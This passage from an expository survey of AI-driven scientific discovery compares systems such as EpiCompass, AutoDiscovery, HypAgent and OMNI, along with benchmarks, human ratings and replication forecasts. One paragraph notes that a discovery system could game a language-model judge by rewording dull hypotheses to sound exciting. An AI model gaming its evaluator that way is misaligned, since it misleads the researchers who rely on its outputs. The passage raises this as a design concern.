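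EpiCompass, a system by Yu and colleagues, can check its beliefs more strictly because every hypothesis is a program that predicts the outcome of an experiment. After each new result, the system runs every hypothesis against all the experiments so far and records which results support or contradict it. A language model then divides its belief among the hypotheses. Before submitting an answer, the system runs a final check, which can lead to further experiments.

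Yu and colleagues compared it with a plain agent and an adapted version of POPPER. The table shows the percentage of hidden laws each recovered in two simulated settings.

| Task and language model | Plain agent | Adapted POPPER | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Enzyme reactions, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Enzyme reactions, Muse Glimmer 30B | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |
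| Altered physical laws, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Altered physical laws, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Altered physical laws, Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |

On a third task, predicting the paths of particles, EpiCompass also had a much lower error than the adapted POPPER with all three models.

The comparison provides little evidence about e-values. The adapted POPPER tests the agent's current hypothesis and reports whether it passed, and the agent then decides what to do. Its effect on enzyme reactions ranged from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 17. The loss may have occurred because a badly designed test can lead an agent to abandon a correct law.

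Belief tracking seems to address the problem it targets. On the physics task with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but did not revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Claims unsupported by the agent's own data fell only from 25.1% to 19.8%. The simulations also let EpiCompass run new experiments on request and guarantee that a hidden law exists, whereas a table of survey data does neither.

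### Testing by intervention

Safeguards that rely on more data of the same kind do not catch confounds. OpenHypBench, a benchmark from *Searching for What Matters* (2026), measures this problem by separating discovery from validation. It contains 15 simulated datasets with 351 planted effects, built from the variable names and value ranges of real datasets. The system being tested is given only the table and the name of an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. Some variables are decoys, which correlate with real causes but do not affect the outcome.

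The evaluator has the hidden causal model that generated the table. Suppose a system claims that customers become six percentage points more likely to leave once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. The evaluator sets the number of days to different values in the model and generates the outcomes again. Setting the value directly stops the variable's usual causes from affecting it, so any association due to a shared cause disappears. The claim passes only if its form, direction and conditions are right and its effect size is within 10% of the true one.

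The datasets have between one and ten million rows, so few false claims are due to chance. Two groups of half a million customers would ordinarily differ by about 0.1 percentage points from sampling alone. Most false claims would therefore replicate on another million rows.

About a fifth of AutoDiscovery's distinct hypotheses passed (a precision of 0.21), and it recovered 38% of the planted effects. A language model that never analysed the data had a precision of 0.18 and recovered 33%. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a precision of 0.31 and recovered 39%. *Searching for What Matters* suggests that the reward for surprise may lead AutoDiscovery to favour unexpected associations over real but unsurprising causes.

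That explanation is plausible, but the benchmark may also favour conventional guesses, because a language model proposed the planted effects. AutoDiscovery was designed to find associations in a dataset, but the benchmark scores its output as exact causal claims, so a hypothesis with the right variable and the wrong threshold fails completely.

Outside a simulation, intervention is usually the hardest safeguard to apply. A company can randomise a discount within days, but a drug trial takes years, and nobody can randomise a patient's age. Intervention also doesn't remove trivial results, since a real cause can have an effect that nobody cares about.

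### Paying for better predictions

These safeguards mostly act after the search has chosen a hypothesis. A predictive reward would change what the search looks for, by paying only when a finding improves predictions of data that the system has not seen:

reward = error on new data without the finding − error on the same data with it

Measuring learning progress on fresh observations requires a predictive model that can incorporate what the system finds. A system with a frozen observer, such as AutoDiscovery, would need a separate model for this.

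Suppose a system predicts how long patients take to recover. Recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 days, so always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 100. In a sample of 200 patients, dice rolls have a correlation of 0.16 with recovery time (p = 0.02), and severity of illness has a correlation of 0.37. The true correlations are 0 and 0.3. The system fits a straight line for each finding and uses it to predict recovery times in new patients. If b is the correlation in the sample and ρ is the true correlation, the expected reward is 100 · (2bρ − b²).

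| Finding | Error in the original sample | Expected error in new patients | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Dice rolls | 97.4 | 102.6 | −2.6 |
| Severity | 86.3 | 91.5 | 8.5 |

The severity and dice findings both improve predictions in the original sample, but only severity improves them in new patients. The dice make those predictions worse, so the dice finding earns no reward. A redundant finding also earns no reward, because once the model uses severity, adding a second column with the same ratings on another scale cannot reduce the error.

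Chance can still affect the reward. With 200 new patients, the dice would appear to help about 13% of the time. If the system ignores negative rewards, each fluke adds 0.15 on average, and about 60 of them add up to the reward for the real finding. Flukes would then become a steady source of reward again, like the noisy television. The system should therefore subtract losses as well as add gains, or use far more new data. With 2,000 new patients, the dice would appear to help less than once in 5,000 attempts.

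*Searching for What Matters* introduces a benchmark along with an agent called HypAgent, which uses a related score. HypAgent subtracts what its accepted findings explain about the outcome, then looks for the variable that explains the largest share of what remains. It had a precision of 0.47 and recovered 51% of the planted effects, the best result on the benchmark. Without the subtraction, its precision fell by 0.15 and it produced 68.8% more duplicates. HypAgent computes the score on data it already has, which is reasonable with millions of rows. But with only 200 rows, a useless variable with ten categories would seem to explain 4.5% of the variation on average.

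A predictive reward does not remove confounds. If doctors give a useless drug mainly to younger patients, knowing who took the drug will also help predict recovery in the next group. To exclude such findings, the system would have to predict the results of experiments in which someone changes the treatment.

Checking predictions against new data can also be slow. AutoDiscovery can test 500 hypotheses in about ten hours, but cancer may take years to return after treatment. Holding back part of an existing dataset avoids the wait, but each reward based on the held-back data reveals something about it. If the system tried 500 findings as useless as dice rolls on the same 200 held-back patients, the best of them would appear to reduce the error by about 4, roughly half as much as a real discovery would.

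The choice of prediction target largely determines what counts as progress. A system that must predict every column of a health survey can keep earning small rewards for trivial correlations, while one that must predict only recovery time may earn nothing for discovering the cause of the disease. Averaging over all patients also undervalues rare conditions. A finding that halves the error for one patient in 10,000 reduces the average error by only 0.005%. Someone has to decide which outcomes matter and how much weight each one gets, because prediction error does not determine either.

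The hardest cases are anomalies that no available theory predicts. Neither a predictive reward nor a learning-progress reward would have given Penzias and Wilson a reason to keep investigating the hiss in their antenna. StatefulDiscovery's use of surprise partly solves this problem, because an unexpected result can stay on the list of topics without earning a reward. The list would fill up with flukes unless the system first repeated the measurement to check that the result recurred, as the hiss would have.

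## Judging which findings matter

Replication and predictive checks help establish whether a finding is true, but not whether it matters. People judge that whenever they choose a research topic or decide which papers to read. A discovery system could use their judgement by asking them to rate its findings, or by having a language model imitate their ratings. Both approaches need ratings that track importance, which are hard to get.

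### What surprised the annotators

Agarwal and colleagues compared AutoDiscovery's reward, Bayesian surprise, with three simpler ones. The simpler rewards were the shares of "yes" answers the language model gave when asked directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They collected 1,620 hypotheses from searches of four datasets, and three people with a master's degree or doctorate rated each one. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

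| Reward used in the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Annotators found 67% of the hypotheses chosen by Bayesian surprise surprising, with a plausible range of 63% to 71%. For the other rewards, the figure was 11% to 21%. Asking the model what was surprising worked worst, probably because the question was about the hypothesis, not the result. For example, the claim that left-handed people pay more for their mortgages sounds surprising, but an analysis will most likely find no such effect, which is an unsurprising result.

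Annotators answered four questions about each hypothesis: whether they believed it, whether knowing the answer could be useful to them, whether knowing it could be useful to science, and whether the hypothesis was interesting. No question was about whether a result was surprising, so the surprise score probably compares the annotators' beliefs with what the analysis found. If so, the 67% means that people and the model often make the same wrong predictions about a dataset.

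This counts in AutoDiscovery's favour, because it suggests that the model's expectations are not unusual. But people who share those expectations will also be surprised by the same false findings. In the earlier example of weak tests, most of the null results missed a real effect, but an expert told only that the analysis had found nothing would be surprised by every one. In the Open Science Collaboration's replications, more surprising effects were somewhat less likely to replicate, so an expert's surprise is a better reason to repeat a study than to believe it.

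It is also unclear how expert the annotators were. Agarwal and colleagues call them domain experts, but recruited them through Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Annotators needed a degree in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences, but AutoDiscovery's datasets also cover economics and human behaviour. Annotators who said they knew a subject well were surprised almost as often as those who did not (62% against 64%). If specialists had already known most of the findings, the gap should have been larger, unless annotators misjudged their own familiarity.

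The published numbers have two small inconsistencies. The overall figure of 67% is higher than the figure for any of the three familiarity groups, which is impossible if it is an ordinary average of them. The paper's introduction mentions only "500+ hypotheses", so 1,620 may be the number of ratings, three for each of 540 hypotheses. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between Bayesian surprise and the other rewards.

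### Why every reward scored alike on interest

The ratings for interest and usefulness barely differ between the four rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both qualities are too subjective to measure well, and that automatic measures of them are unlikely to help guide a search. On this view, a designer cannot build a reward for scientific significance, and surprise may be the best substitute available.

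Another reading is that significance is measurable but this survey could not detect it. The annotators moved a slider between "false" and "true" to answer whether knowing the truth about a hypothesis *could* be useful to the scientific community. Almost any knowledge could be useful to someone, so high ratings are unsurprising. The typical annotator spent about a minute on each of 20 hypotheses. Annotators also never had to choose between hypotheses, as a scientist with money for only one experiment must.

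The hypotheses from the four searches may also have been about equally interesting, since the same model proposed all of them from the same datasets and with the same instruction to be creative. They did differ in how often they surprised people, so the searches did not all find the same things.

Mixing in trivial hypotheses as a control group, such as the one about January patients and gloves, would help to separate these explanations. If annotators also gave these 0.75 for interest, the fault would lie in the survey's inability to detect triviality. If they gave them 0.2, the survey could detect it, and AutoDiscovery's hypotheses really would be similar in interest.

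Some evidence suggests that specialists can tell apart ideas about their own work. *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, by the philosopher of science Donal Khosrowi, describes a test in which Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rate 4,400 ideas generated by a language model. The leaders gave nearly a quarter of the ideas at least 4 out of 5, and gave 394 the top mark. Gu and Krenn then trained two systems to predict the ratings and report that the systems did so accurately, which would be difficult if the ratings were arbitrary.

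This supports the second interpretation, although a rating of interest is only a first impression. Nobody knows yet how many of the 394 ideas will lead to anything important.

### People in front of a noisy television

Relying on people also assumes that human curiosity resists noise better than an artificial agent's does. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested this with a human version of the noisy-TV maze in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025). They recruited 63 people through the campus website of EPFL, a university in Lausanne, and analysed the behaviour of 57.

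Participants saw one image at a time and clicked one of three disks to move to another. Six images formed a path to the goal, and two were traps whose only exit led back to the start. Another 50 images made up the random part. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a random one of these 50. From there, two disks led to another random image and the third always led back to the path.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each person could in practice reach only one, because the chance of reaching another was about one in 100 million. Those whose goal paid 2 francs therefore believed they had the most to gain from looking further.

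The 2-franc group took longer to return to their goal and spent more time among the random images than the others. Their searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds, whereas an agent seeking information gain would have lost interest. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random part, although they had already found the best prize. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole path from memory, so they were not simply lost.

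Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted models with different intrinsic rewards to the participants' choices. Novelty explained the choices best, followed by information gain, and both did better than surprise. The number of random images helps explain why their novelty would not wear off. Under the 1/√N formula from the coin example, 100 visits to a single image reduce the reward to 0.1, but 100 visits spread evenly over 50 images reduce it only to 0.71 for each image.

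The study may understate how strongly the random part can hold people's attention. The team excluded six participants, two because they did not finish and four as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions. Those four could instead have been the people most absorbed by the random images. The conclusion about novelty is also tentative, because the models have about 30 adjustable parameters and the team regards them as summaries of behaviour that may not match what people were thinking.

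The result applies only loosely to scientists. The participants were 24 years old on average, worked alone for a few francs and looked at meaningless images. Scientists can ask why results vary, and they have to convince colleagues and funders that the search is worth continuing. Some of the participants' searching was also sensible, because they knew that better prizes existed and could not know that these were out of reach. Scientists are often in the same position. The experiment measured where people went, not which images they thought important, so it provides little evidence about scientific judgement. But it is evidence against assuming that a search will avoid noise just because a person directs it.

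### Borrowing human taste

Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for interest always miss something and that optimising them leads to absurd results. They propose using a language model instead, since it has learned from a huge amount of writing what people find interesting or boring. Their system, OMNI, combines the model's judgments with learning progress.

OMNI first weights each task by how quickly the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to predict which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of any task the model labels boring by 0.001, so a boring task that started with ten times the weight of an interesting one ends up with a hundredth of the interesting task's weight.

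In the simplified Minecraft game, with its 15 useful tasks and 90 dull variations, agents trained with OMNI learned 82 tasks, including 14 useful ones. Agents that followed learning progress alone learned 55, including 9 useful ones, and agents that practised random tasks learned 4, including 3 useful ones. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, OMNI's agents learned 8 tasks and those following learning progress learned 4.

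OMNI's agents therefore also learned more of the boring tasks in the Minecraft game, about 68 against 46, even though OMNI steered them away from practising these. An agent that has learned to collect wood needs little extra practice to collect five pieces. Similarly, a good theory of a disease can predict many small correlations, so researchers don't have to discover them one at a time. But the boring tasks in the game were variations on the useful ones, whereas most of the arbitrary correlations in a health survey do not follow from any theory.

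The language model's judgements worked almost as well as those of an ideal judge the researchers built for comparison. The task was easy, though, because collecting six pieces of wood is obviously similar to collecting five. AutoDiscovery's human study is a harder test of the same idea, and its result is not encouraging. People rated the hypotheses 0.74 for interest when the model's judgements of interest guided the search, compared with 0.73 when Bayesian surprise guided it. This comparison is uninformative, however, if the survey could not detect interest.

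A research system could also learn to exploit the judge. Zhang and colleagues argue against formulas for interest by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law also applies to a language model's verdict. A system that writes its own hypotheses can reword them to sound more exciting, which the agent in the Minecraft game cannot do with its tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a follow-up in which a model invents new tasks, adds a second check that compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive. The check should catch repetition, but a dull idea described in impressive language could still pass.

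The model may also learn researchers' existing taste, including its faults. Khosrowi points out that published papers are a heavily filtered sample of the ideas researchers have considered, and that funding, hype and publication bias affect which ideas get through. A disease that few laboratories study produces few enthusiastic papers, so a model that learned from those papers may rate it as unimportant. Human experts are biased too, but not all in the same ways. If thousands of laboratories used one model to choose their questions, they would all share its blind spots.

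### Forecasting which findings will replicate

It is easier to judge whether a finding is true than whether it matters, in that a replication can eventually show who was right about its truth. One way to collect people's judgements is a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates. A final price of $0.70 for a contract that pays $1 implies a 70% chance that the study will replicate.

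Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran such markets in April 2023 on 30 published claims from six fields, of which 17 later replicated. Some markets had only software traders, trained on 402 earlier replication studies. These traders, which were not language models, used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, its authors and where it was published. In the hybrid markets, researchers from the relevant field traded alongside the software. Fifteen of the claims also had markets with only researchers.

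In the table, a price above $0.50 counts as a forecast that the claim will replicate. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the price and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Traders | Claims | Correct forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
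| Software only | 30 | 17 | 0.249 |
| Software and researchers | 30 | 16 | 0.246 |
| Researchers only | 15 | 9 | 0.244 |

None of these markets did noticeably better than tossing a coin. Of the 15 claims that all three types of market covered, the researchers' markets judged 9 correctly, the software-only markets 8, and the hybrid markets 7. Samples this small could easily have failed to reveal real skill.

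Chakravorti and colleagues are more positive, because the hybrid markets had a lower average error than the software in four of the six fields. But they measured error as the absolute difference between price and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. Predicting with certainty that all 30 claims would replicate would have given an average error of 0.43, lower than the hybrid markets' 0.45.

The software-only markets also show that a forecast can be reasonable on average and still be useless for choosing between findings. Their final prices all lay between $0.61 and $0.76, so they predicted that every claim would replicate. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) notes that a forecast of 30% for every study is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them replicate, but does not help identify which ones will. The paper predicts replication from the original test statistics alone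 and presents this as a cheap alternative to prediction markets. A research system could apply the method to each of its own results with almost no extra work, provided it also accounted for how many analyses it had tried.

Language models have shown more skill at the related task of reproducing published findings. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) had language models reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. The models failed to produce a usable estimate for 11. For the rest, they reached the same conclusion as the original study 80% of the time, but closely matched the size of the effect only 24% of the time. In a subset that human analysts had also reanalysed, the models agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the humans 83%.

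These figures concern repeated analysis of the same data, where a chance result will still appear. A model that agrees with a published conclusion 95% of the time may analyze data well, but it could still be bad at predicting what new data would show. Forecasts could help a system decide which results to replicate first, but on this evidence they cannot replace the replications.

### Worth pursuing

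Even a perfect forecast of replication would not show whether a question is worth pursuing, a quality philosophers call pursuitworthiness. The finding about January patients and gloves is true but not worth investigating, while a proposed cancer treatment with a 5% chance of working may be well worth testing even though it is probably useless. If a working treatment is worth 1,000 units of benefit, the test has an expected value of 50 units. A 90% chance of confirming a correlation worth 10 units has an expected value of 9. Bayesian surprise doesn't account for these benefits because it depends only on the probabilities.

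Khosrowi examines systems that predict which topics scientists will take up, or recommend topics to them. He argues that developers often confuse the two tasks. Scientists may be likely to combine two ideas in a future paper because the combination is promising, or because well-funded laboratories happen to work on both. A good prediction has to account for the funding, even though it is no reason to recommend the topic.

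He also argues that such predictions are hard to evaluate once people act on them. Suppose a system lists 100 topics, 40 of which would have become popular anyway. A funder trusts the list and pays for 50 of them, chosen at random. If funding guarantees popularity, those 50 become popular, along with 20 of the other 50. The system's accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, although the system has no new information and the topics are no better.

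Forecasts of replication largely avoid this problem, because betting on an effect does not change whether it is real. Measures of importance such as citation counts are more exposed, because they would partly reflect a system's recommendations if many researchers followed them.

Khosrowi's last concern is about values. He cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that science should seek *significant* truths, those that serve people's needs. On this view, data about past research cannot settle what is significant, because that depends on what people need and care about. Khosrowi objects to having people set the goals and machines find the best way of reaching them, because goals often change during the research. Machine learning researchers, for example, took up many questions about bias and fairness only after their earlier work had raised them.

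Kosmos is evidence for this objection, because it often pursues irrelevant findings even though a scientist sets its objective at the start. People may therefore need to redirect a search while it runs.

Khosrowi deliberately offers no criterion for what is worth pursuing, because people disagree about it. This leaves a designer without a reward to program, but asking people more specific questions might help. A doctor may struggle to rate how interesting a finding is on a scale from 0 to 1, but can say whether it would change a prescription. A researcher can say which of two findings they would spend the next month on. People's answers would still differ, but each would be about a choice that the person actually faces.

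### When gatekeepers reject the unfamiliar

The main objection to relying on human judgement is that people may reject the discoveries they most need help to find. Khosrowi distinguishes worthwhile research that people would do anyway from worthwhile research that they would overlook without a machine. He describes a system by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans that is designed to suggest "alien" hypotheses, which researchers are unlikely to think of because nobody has the right combination of expertise and colleagues. Sourati and Evans report that these hypotheses outperform published discoveries. A reviewer with conventional taste might reject them as strange.

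The objection is plausible, but human gatekeepers can also be too receptive to interesting or novel results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, and the participants in Lausanne were drawn to novelty even when it earned them nothing. Replacing people with a model would not necessarily help. Khosrowi warns that systems trained on existing research may combine familiar ideas well but struggle to find new ways to think about a problem.

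A biased judge can still be better than none when reading time is short. Suppose a system produces 1,000 true findings, ten of them important, and a scientist has time to read 40, chosen at random from those that are accepted. A judge accepts only half of the important findings and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The table compares this judge with no screening, where every finding is accepted, and with three such judges who err independently, where a finding is accepted if any of them accepts it.

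| Screening | Important findings accepted | Other findings accepted | Important findings among the 40 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 0.4 |
| One judge | 5 | 50 | 3.7 |
| Any one of three judges | 8.8 | 141 | 2.3 |

With one judge, the scientist reads about nine times as many important findings as without screening, even though the judge rejects half of the important ones. Three judges reject far fewer important findings but accept more unimportant ones, so the scientist reads fewer important ones in the same time. One judge is better for a single busy reader. A large field with many readers might prefer three, because together they can read all 150 accepted findings and would miss only one important finding in eight.

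This is harder to arrange because each judge has to look at all 1,000 findings so that the scientist can read 40, and few experts would agree to do that. A language model could easily do it, but three copies of the same model would make mostly the same mistakes, so the second and third would recover few of the discoveries the first had rejected.
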